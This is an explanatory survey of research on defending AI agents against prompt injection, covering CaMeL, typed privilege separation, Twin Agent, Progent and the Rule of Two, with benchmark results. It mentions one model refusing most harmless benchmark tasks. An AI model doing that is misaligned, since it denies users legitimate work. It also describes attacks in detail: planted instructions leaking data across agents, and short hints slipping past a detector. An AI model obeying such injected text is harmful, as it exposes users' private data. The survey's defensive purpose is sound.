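Many assistants, including Gemini, divide their work among specialist agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each specialist with CaMeL does not protect the whole group.

In one demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A specialist agent fetches the records from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction. CaMeL works as intended in both agents, so neither agent's privileged model reads the records. But the coordinator then includes the summary in its request to a second specialist, which sends messages. That specialist treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model reads the whole request, including the attacker's instruction. The model then writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

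The researchers call this "boundary laundering". It resembles the source laundering in OpenClaw's memory, except that the text loses its source between agents instead of between sessions.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The summary is passed as a variable, with its labels attached.

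To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialists and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

Every attack that succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL used boundary laundering.

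AssetOpsBench is a set of industrial maintenance tasks that require several agents. On these tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Some tasks turned out to need an extra step only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the coordinator's program continued anyway.

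Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering, and its interpreter, like CaMeL's, does not account for variables that a skipped step would have changed. It does not retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through repeated runs. The researchers tested only a hierarchy in which each specialist answers to one coordinator. They left systems where agents message each other freely to future work.

For the newest models in the table, CaMeL provides almost no extra protection against these fixed attacks to offset its drawbacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. They already rarely succeeded against Fable 5, perhaps partly because it refused more than half of the benchmark's harmless tasks. The case for CaMeL therefore depends on whether it can stop attackers who adapt, since they have beaten most defences that rely on the model's own judgement. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody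 has yet systematically tested CaMeL or FIDES against such attackers. An adaptive attacker could not succeed through more persuasive wording alone, because the privileged model never reads it. The attacker would have to do harm using only the steps already in the program, by choosing the values and triggering the branches that the user let untrusted content control.

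## Passing only numbers and fixed choices from reader to actor

CaMeL's planner never reads the user's email, so it has to prepare in advance for everything an email might contain. Type-directed privilege separation relaxes this rule slightly. The quarantined model still reads the untrusted content and has no tools, but it can send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a fixed list, though not free text. The privileged model can then choose its next step based on what the email contained.

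### Why these values cannot carry a command

The developer first writes a schema, which lists the fields the quarantined model may fill in and the type of each. Suppose one field is for the day of a meeting and allows only the seven days of the week. An injection might make the quarantined model answer "Friday" when the sender wrote "Tuesday", and the privileged model would receive the wrong day. An injection might also make it return a request to forward the user's mail, but software would reject that answer because the privileged model may receive only options that the developer wrote.

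Costa and colleagues suggested something similar for FIDES. They rank data types by how much information each can hold, from true-or-false values to choices from a fixed list to text, so a policy can be looser about values that hold little. They left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

Type-directed privilege separation also allows lists and groups of these values. A long list of unrestricted numbers could in principle encode a sentence, so a carefully designed schema would also limit each list's length and each number's range.

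### Scheduling a meeting with a stranger

The developers tested the technique on three agents, one of which schedules meetings. When the user asks to meet someone, the agent exchanges emails with that person until they agree on a time. An ordinary agent reads the replies alongside the user's calendar, so the other person can use a reply to instruct it to reveal the calendar's contents. Hiding the replies from the privileged model would prevent this, but the agent would then have to guess which times suited the other person.

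A language model generated one-week calendars for 200 fictional people. Each calendar had 10 to 30 events in one-hour slots, and every event description contained a marker phrase that stood for private information. The researchers formed 100 random pairs, with one person as the user and the other as the correspondent. A second agent played the correspondent. In the honest version, it tried to find a time. In the malicious version, it answered every email with an injection asking for the week's events and their descriptions. An attack succeeded if the marker phrase appeared in any email from the user's agent.

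In the protected design, the quarantined model reads the email thread and returns the times the correspondent suggested, each chosen from the permitted slots. It also writes a description of the meeting, which the software stores in a variable that the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model compares the suggested times with the calendar. If none suits the user, it proposes others, and a separate model that has not seen the thread writes the email. Once both sides agree, the privileged model books the meeting and the software copies the hidden description into the event.

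The ordinary agent leaked private information in 63 percent of the exchanges, and the protected agent never did. With honest correspondents, the protected agent found a time that suited both people in 91 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary agent.

The test counted only leaked event descriptions. Any scheduling agent reveals something about when its user is free, and a dishonest correspondent could keep rejecting times to learn more. The permitted slots do not prevent this, because rejecting a time is a legitimate answer. A limit on the number of emails would reduce the leak.

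### Shopping and fixing bugs

The second agent shops in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A malicious reviewer adds an injection to a review to stop the agent from buying the product that fits the user's request. In the protected version, the quarantined model scores each review for support and relevance. The privileged model uses the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single false score among many has little effect.

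The third agent repairs software using bug reports that anyone can submit. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the repair and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model that has not seen the report uses this information to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then makes the repair.

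| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary → protected (%) | Attack success rate, ordinary → protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |

Utility fell only in bug fixing, where the protected agent solved about a third fewer problems. The developers say this is because the wording of a bug report matters. A user might explain what the program should have done, for example, and a category and some line numbers can't convey that. The schema for this agent also took a lot of testing to get right.

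An agent handling email can arrange a meeting with little more than a list of times, but it needs the details of what went wrong to answer a complaint.

The zeros come from tests with fixed injections, not from a search for the best possible attack. As with CaMeL, though, an adaptive attacker could not rely on persuasive wording.

### How much a label can carry

As an illustration, imagine an inbox sorter that gives each email one of five labels: urgent, needs a reply, meeting request, newsletter or other. Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among five labels carries at most

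log<sub>2</sub>(5) ≈ 2.3 bits.

By comparison, 100 characters typed on an English keyboard can carry up to about 650 bits. Ordinary English carries far fewer, but 100 characters are still enough for a command. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can get an advertisement labelled "urgent", but can't make the sorter forward the user's invoices, because no label means "forward the invoices".

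As with a false "yes" in the calendar rule, the harm depends on what the answer triggers. Costa and colleagues mention a list of possible tasks that includes scheduling a meeting and forwarding an email. If choosing "forward email" made the agent forward the message without further checks, a sender could cause that with even fewer bits.

*Measure Before You Train* (2026) describes a real inbox sorter with four message types and three levels of urgency. That makes 12 combinations, or about 3.6 bits per email. The version in use marks a message as highly urgent if its subject or preview contains a word such as "urgent", "asap" or "deadline". A sender can therefore raise a message's urgency without any injection.

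Replacing the word list with a language model would not make the labels reliable. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five systems sort news articles into four topics. Text added to an article changed the label to the attacker's choice in 15 to 54 percent of the cases where this was possible, depending on the system. The researchers also tested an alarm for low-confidence answers, set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless articles. On three of the systems, it missed 51 to 70 percent of the labels changed by one simple attack. When they adapted the attack to raise the model's confidence, the alarm missed at least 99 percent.

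Liu, Wang and Xiao (*FlipJev*, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probabilities of fixed answers. Common injections changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. They then used an automated search to find one short text for each set of documents. These texts reversed the answer for 43 percent of documents that the search had not used, and for 47 percent in a task about emails. Restricting the output limits the damage from a wrong answer, but manipulation can still cause one.

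### Correctly formatted lies

False values matter more when the agent uses them to spend money or choose a product. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that deal with other companies' agents. A model converts each incoming message into fields such as price per night and star rating, and ordinary software checks them. Names need free text, so the software replaces each with a placeholder such as "hotel_3" before the assistant reads the message.

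In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, this conversion reduced the success rate of manipulation attacks from 55.3 to 1.1 percent. The assistant still covered 94.5 percent of the user's goals, compared with 95.4 percent without the conversion. The schemas contained 112 to 217 fields, depending on the subject. A language model wrote them from examples of honest conversations, which saves developers some work, although the researchers recommend human review.

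Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that a false price passes if it has the right format. It may even be more convincing, because the conversion removes pushy sales language that could have led the assistant to treat the price as suspect. They found that about three-quarters of the attacks that still worked against their full system involved genuine products or add-ons that served the seller more than the user. The schema could not distinguish useful offers from unnecessary ones.

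*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem with payments. The paper's defence uses a model to extract only the values the agent needs, in the expected format, and to remove text that triggers tool calls. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the defence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest attack from 26.5 to 0.5 percent, but utility without an attack fell from 61.9 to 48.5 percent.

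But if an attacker planted a false email address for someone the user wanted to pay, the defence would let it through, much as Willison's design did with Bob's address. A stricter schema could allow only people already in the user's address book, which would exclude the attacker's address. The quarantined model might still choose the wrong person, though, and the user would have to add any new contact separately.

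### Free text in prefilled fields

The same approach can protect much of a prefilled form. The table shows how a developer might apply it to a payment form that an agent fills in from an emailed invoice. This example design has not been tested.

| Field | What the quarantined model may return | What a dishonest sender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of the user's existing suppliers | Get the wrong supplier selected |
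| Amount | A number below a set limit | Inflate the amount |
| Account | Nothing, because software looks it up | Affect it only through the choice of supplier |
| Note | Free text | Write almost anything |

The note is the difficult field because it needs free text, as do event titles, summaries and most email replies. The scheduling agent's hidden variable keeps this text away from the privileged model, but the user will read it once the software puts it in the form. As with the false notices in Copilot's summaries, the user may trust a fraudulent phone number in the form more than in the original email.

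Another agent may also read the text later, so the saved form would need to keep the text's untrusted label, as a calendar would for an event's title. Willison warned in 2023 that an injection can survive when developers pass one model's output to another, and said they should treat everything derived from the quarantined model's output as contaminated.

Dividing free text into named fields does not make it safe for the privileged model. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) splits an email assistant into a reader and an actor. The reader fills in a form with the sender, the subject, a summary and a list of action items, and only the actor can send mail. Cheng and Tsao tried 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent. None succeeded against the divided assistant, but injected content still appeared in 63.7 percent of the reader's summaries.

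Separating the tools provided most of the protection. When Cheng and Tsao used the form with a single agent, 92 attacks succeeded, but only two succeeded when they separated the agents and let the reader write an ordinary summary instead. They did not test attacks designed to survive the summary. In Ma and colleagues' memory experiments, many attacks against PrivSep survived summarizing.

Replies are harder to secure than forms because the text leaves the user's account. The scheduling agent avoids the problem by writing its emails from permitted times and never from the correspondent's words. This works for "Tuesday at three suits me" but not for answering a question about a contract. A developer could let the quarantined model draft that answer using only the email thread. An injection could corrupt the draft but could not add private data from elsewhere in the mailbox. However, the draft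 would lack useful information from the user's other messages and files. If the quarantined model could read those too, the user would have to check each draft for information that the recipient should not see.

### Short hints instead of fixed choices

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later design by some of the developers of type-directed privilege separation, lets a little free text pass from reader to actor. It divides the work between an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted content but cannot take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent, which can take those actions but cannot read that content. The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done.

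At each step, the Explore Agent works out what it would do next and whether the Safe Agent has enough information to do the same. If not, it sends a hint. The hint only has to supply the missing detail, because the Safe Agent already knows the task and its own progress. Hints are limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. Software cuts off or blocks longer hints, and a detector screens the rest for injections. In the bug-fixing version, the Safe Agent's instructions also describe hints as untrusted background information.

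The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the latest models tend to need long injections. Hu and colleagues tested the design on bug reports, AgentDojo, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark. In the bug-fixing test, they also tested a version in which the two agents could not communicate.

| Test and model | Agent | Utility (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
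|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 61.2 | 97.0 |
| | No communication | 0 | 0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |
| Customer management and finance, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 95.0 | 10.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0 | 3.3 |
| Customer management and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ordinary | 96.7 | 26.7 |
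| | Twin Agent | 93.3 | 3.3 |

Twin Agent kept its utility in bug fixing, where the typed design had lost 23 percentage points. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different sets of problems, though they used the same model and drew on the same collection of bug reports. The comparison with CaMeL is slightly unfair because the researchers gave CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, which they say lowered its utility from about 35 percent.

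AgentDojo's overall figure also obscures a large loss in the Slack tasks, where utility fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. Utility rose slightly in the office tasks and by more in travel and banking. In bug fixing with hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

### What the hints give up

A hint such as "the customer wants a refund by Friday" could help an inbox agent write a useful reply, but a 100-character hint could also contain a request to forward an invoice. The Safe Agent reads the hint as text, so its security again depends on a model resisting an injection and a detector recognizing one.

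Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. They used a language model to search for short hints that might get past the detector and persuade the Safe Agent to alter or delete a file. They then wrote an injection to make the Explore Agent copy such a hint word for word, and the injection worked every time.

The Safe Agent never obeyed the hints in single-step tests, but over complete tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). Malicious hints passed the detector in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent usually checked their claims against the code before acting. In one failure, a hint described the attacker's change as a missing piece of the program. The Safe Agent inspected the file and searched for related code, but eventually made the change.

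The researchers reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none worked again. They conclude that success was partly random. This is only limited reassurance for users of ambient agents, because an attacker can keep sending the same email, and a later attempt might work. The researchers did not test attacks that adapt over several turns, because doing so would have cost too much.

As Hu and colleagues raised the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, both utility and attack success tended to rise, although they measured utility on only 20 problems. The limit applies to each hint separately, so a compromised Explore Agent can send another hint at the next step.

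Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could defeat it. An inbox agent could use fixed choices for sorting and scheduling, and hints only for replies that depend on an email's wording. Limiting hints this way would put fewer tasks at risk, but the replies would still need a separate check before the agent sent them.

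## Progent: rules on every tool call

CaMeL, typed values and short hints all divide an agent into a part that reads and a part that acts. With Progent, one model still reads the email and chooses the actions, but separate software checks each tool call before it runs. Even if an injection manipulates the model, any tool call the attacker causes still has to pass the check.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

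The design combines two ideas from the 1970s. Least privilege, one of the security principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. A reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, is a component that must check every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

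An assistant connected to a mailbox usually has far more access than least privilege would allow, because its credential lets it read, send and delete mail whatever its current task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take there.

### Rules for tools and their arguments

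*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applied both ideas to AI agents. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is the user. Conditions can also compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a pattern in text.

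When the agent makes a tool call, Progent first checks for a rule that forbids it, and blocks the call if it finds one. Otherwise, it blocks the call unless another rule allows it. By default, the agent receives an error message for a blocked call, with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can carry on. No language model takes part in the check, so persuasive wording can't affect it.

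Shi and colleagues work through the kind of request that CaMeL handles badly, in which a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so Progent lets the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has the name, Progent restricts posts to that user. An injection in one of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

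### A language model drafts the rules

Writing a new policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It sees the call but not the result at this point, so the result can't influence the decision. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.

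That last step is Progent's weak point, because the model reads the attacker's text while deciding what the agent may do. That text can include an instruction to add the permission the attacker needs.

Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

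*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Any other proposal needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects such requests. The agent's permissions can shrink automatically, but they can't grow without approval.

The solver can detect that a proposal adds permissions, but not whether the user would want them. In the example, acting on either the email listing the jobs or the email containing the injection requires new permissions, and the agent receives both emails in the same way. Whoever approves the changes has to decide which permissions the user would want.

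Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent also does not track where a tool call's arguments came from. If an attacker planted a false address for Bob in the meeting notes, as in the CaMeL example, Progent could block that address only if a rule already contained Bob's real one.

### Results from Progent's developers

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little effect on utility. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones.

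In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the 1.0 percent rate, which mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules while reading injected text. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed, the rate was 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. Updates probably helped because most of them tightened the rules.

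No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each request for more permissions. But the researchers assumed that the reviewer would reject any malicious address, and people in the approval experiments were far less careful. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, which would still keep the number of requests down.

The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks on the rule writer, including an automated search, and again approved every request. They report that attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues put the resulting rates at roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent.

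Two choices made the test easier. Shi and colleagues permanently allowed read-only tools they considered non-sensitive, so the model did not have to write rules for them. They excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. Progent also does not cover attacks that change only the agent's written answers, such as the product recommendations in the GPT-5 experiments.

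Unlike CaMeL, Progent can protect an existing agent without a redesign. A user can run it as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its outside tools. But the proxy can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools, so it falls short of a reference monitor, which has to check every action.

### A reproduction on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer. They used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every injection for that setting, and ran the whole study three times. For the adaptive attack, they disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, so that the rule writer would permit it. The table shows average percentages, with utility measured under attack.

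| Setting | Measure | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Attack success | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| | Utility | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Slack | Attack success | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| | Utility | 47.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Office | Attack success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Utility | 56.3 | 28.5 | 27.1 |
| Average | Attack success | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| | Utility | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

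Progent stopped most of the attacks. But in the office tasks, which are the closest to an inbox assistant's work, it halved utility and prevented nothing, because no attack had succeeded there without it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, to write the first policy and update it after tool calls. An agent that runs every half hour would make these extra calls all day.

The adaptive result is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack by hand and did not refine it with an automated search. They also did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only tools that the policy already allowed, which may be the most promising approach against a system like this. The adaptive attack may have done worse than the ordinary one because disguising the action made the injection sound less like a command, so the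 agent was less likely to obey it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building its own security tools on the same principle, though they state these limits plainly.

The small model also limits the utility findings. Shi and colleagues found little loss of utility when GPT-4o wrote the rules, so part of the loss here probably came from Qwen2.5-7B writing bad rules.

### Progent on a command line

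Nguyen and colleagues got much worse results in October 2026 when they adapted Progent to INFUSE, their test of agents that type commands into a computer. They also built a simplified gate based on CaMeL and tested both defences on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task in each condition. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Attack success: none | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: none | CaMeL-style | Progent |
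|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | – | – | – |

Neither Progent nor the CaMeL-style gate clearly reduced attack success on any model. The gate barely changed it. Progent increased it for Sonnet 4.6, the only change too large to attribute to chance, but Sonnet's baseline may be misleadingly low because a spending limit cut its runs short in the main experiment. Progent also cut utility by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with utility figures.

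These results provide little evidence about CaMeL itself, because Nguyen and colleagues left out its interpreter and quarantined model. A single agent read everything, and the gate only checked the agent's commands against a policy based on the user's request.

The Progent adaptation is closer to the original, keeping the rule format and blocking anything not explicitly allowed. But its rules are harder to apply to shell commands. A "send email" tool has a separate recipient field that a rule can check, whereas a shell command is a line of free text that can do almost anything. The adaptation breaks each command into simpler operations and checks those. Some of the attacks ask for a small edit to a project file, such as a lower version number for a package. An agent repairing software has to edit project files anyway, so a rule that allows the repair may also allow the attack.

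The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. A model judged an agent compromised if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, and the matching instructions for human judges counted unsuccessful attempts too. A gate that blocked the harmful command might therefore have received no credit. Shi and colleagues noticed a similar problem with one AgentDojo attack, where the benchmark counted blocked calls as successful attacks, and corrected those results by hand.

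Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own adaptations. The results matter most for agents such as OpenClaw, which can run commands on the user's computer. An inbox assistant with a few well-defined mail and calendar tools is more like the agents in AgentDojo.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo is itself biased because it makes planning unusually easy. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agent has to change its plan along the way in only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, a stricter count than the one by FIDES's developers. The scarcity of such tasks may help explain why so few of Progent's updates needed approval.

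AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank might require an emailed one-time code for a payment above $500. An agent asked only to make a payment then has to read the inbox and follow the bank's instruction. Tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from instead of 20.

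| Agent | Utility without attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o with Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Progent | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with CaMeL | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 4.5 completed 10 of the 60 tasks with Progent and 43 without it. Its utility on daily-life tasks, such as managing email and paying bills, fell from 90 to 25 percent. Li and colleagues found that Progent's rule writer had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, because it has to write its program without the information the agent will find later.

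Progent reduced Sonnet 4.5's utility by 55 percentage points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, and their adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Sonnet to only 3 percent. A stronger attacker would give Progent more to prevent. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, which suits an agent working overnight but leaves out the human approvals that Progent and CaMeL can use when their rules are too strict.

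Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injections, did better on this test. It completed 55 percent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time. In INFUSE, the same training lowered the attack success rate on a 70-billion-parameter model from 29.6 to 7.8 percent. But neither study included the kind of adaptive search that had almost always beaten Meta-SecAlign.

Every AgentDyn task requires replanning, and almost no AgentDojo tasks do. An ambient agent's tasks will usually fall somewhere in between, with a weekly summary closer to AgentDojo and an instruction to deal with anything urgent closer to AgentDyn.

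### Permissions for each feature

An ambient agent does many of the same jobs every day, so a developer could write fixed rules for each feature instead of having a model write new ones for each task. Progent supports such rules, and Shi and colleagues' handwritten rules stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench. The table gives an untested example of how this might work for an inbox assistant.

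| Feature | What it may do | What the rules block | What a dishonest sender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | Give a message one of five labels | Everything else, including sending and deleting | Get a sales offer labelled "urgent" |
| Summarizer | Read messages and write a summary | Loading links or images, sending, saving memories | Mislead the user |
| Prefiller | Read a thread and save a draft reply | Sending, adding recipients | Influence the wording of the draft |

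These rules would remove the weak point in Progent's design, because no model would update them after reading an attacker's email. Checking them would require no extra model calls. Permissions this narrow could also stay in place between runs, which would address the Frontier Model Forum's concern about recurring tasks.

The features would have to run separately, because one agent doing all three jobs in the same session would need all their permissions at once, and an injection in a message it was sorting could make it write a draft. Text can also pass between features, so if the prefiller reads the summary, an injection that survived summarizing will reach it.

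The summarizer's rules would have to cover more than tool calls. A check on Copilot's tool calls would have missed EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image in the answer, so the software that displays the summary must not load images or fetch link previews either.

The prefiller can also leak data if the user sends a draft without reading it closely, so it should have access only to the thread it is answering.

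Narrow standing instructions can have narrow rules. For "add meeting requests to my calendar", a rule could allow new events only if they have no invitees, because an invitation could carry private information to an attacker. For "forward invoices to my accountant", a rule could allow forwarding only to the accountant's address. An injection might still make the agent forward the wrong email, but only to the accountant. No comparable rule exists for "deal with anything urgent", which could require almost any tool or recipient.

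### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply before writing any rules. It lists three properties:

- the agent can process untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session. If it needs all three, it must run under human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta drew on Willison's three conditions for data theft but broadened the last one. An agent that can delete calendar events has the third property even if it can't send anything, so the rule also covers harm that involves no stolen data.

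Meta's example is an email assistant that summarizes new messages, searches the mailbox for context and sends replies. It has all three properties, so the rule would forbid it from working unattended. The table lists Meta's three ways to fix this and what each would mean for an ambient agent.

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | Effect on an ambient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read mail only from trusted senders | It can't sort mail from strangers |
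| Private data | Work without access to sensitive data, as in a test environment | It can't manage a real inbox |
| Changes and outside communication | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It can summarize and draft freely, but a reply to a stranger has to wait |

The last option is the most practical. A daily summary would pass the test, but adding meeting requests to the calendar would not, because the agent reads strangers' mail, has access to a private calendar and changes it. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the sorter in the illustration, since a label changes the mailbox. Meta's aim is to prevent the most serious consequences, so a developer could reasonably exempt labels. But the rule is only a count of properties, and it doesn't help the developer decide how much harm a particular change could do.

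An agent can meet the rule by reading untrusted content in one session and starting a new one before it acts. But if it saves a stranger's claim to memory in the first session, the claim can influence the second, as happened in OpenClaw. The second session is safe only if the developer also treats the saved notes as untrusted input.

Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still give answers containing misinformation, and that a user may approve a request without reading it. It also says the rule fits some popular uses poorly, such as background processes in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective". Its researchers are studying whether other AI agents could supervise instead. That would let an ambient agent keep working overnight, but the agent's safety would again depend on a language model's judgement.
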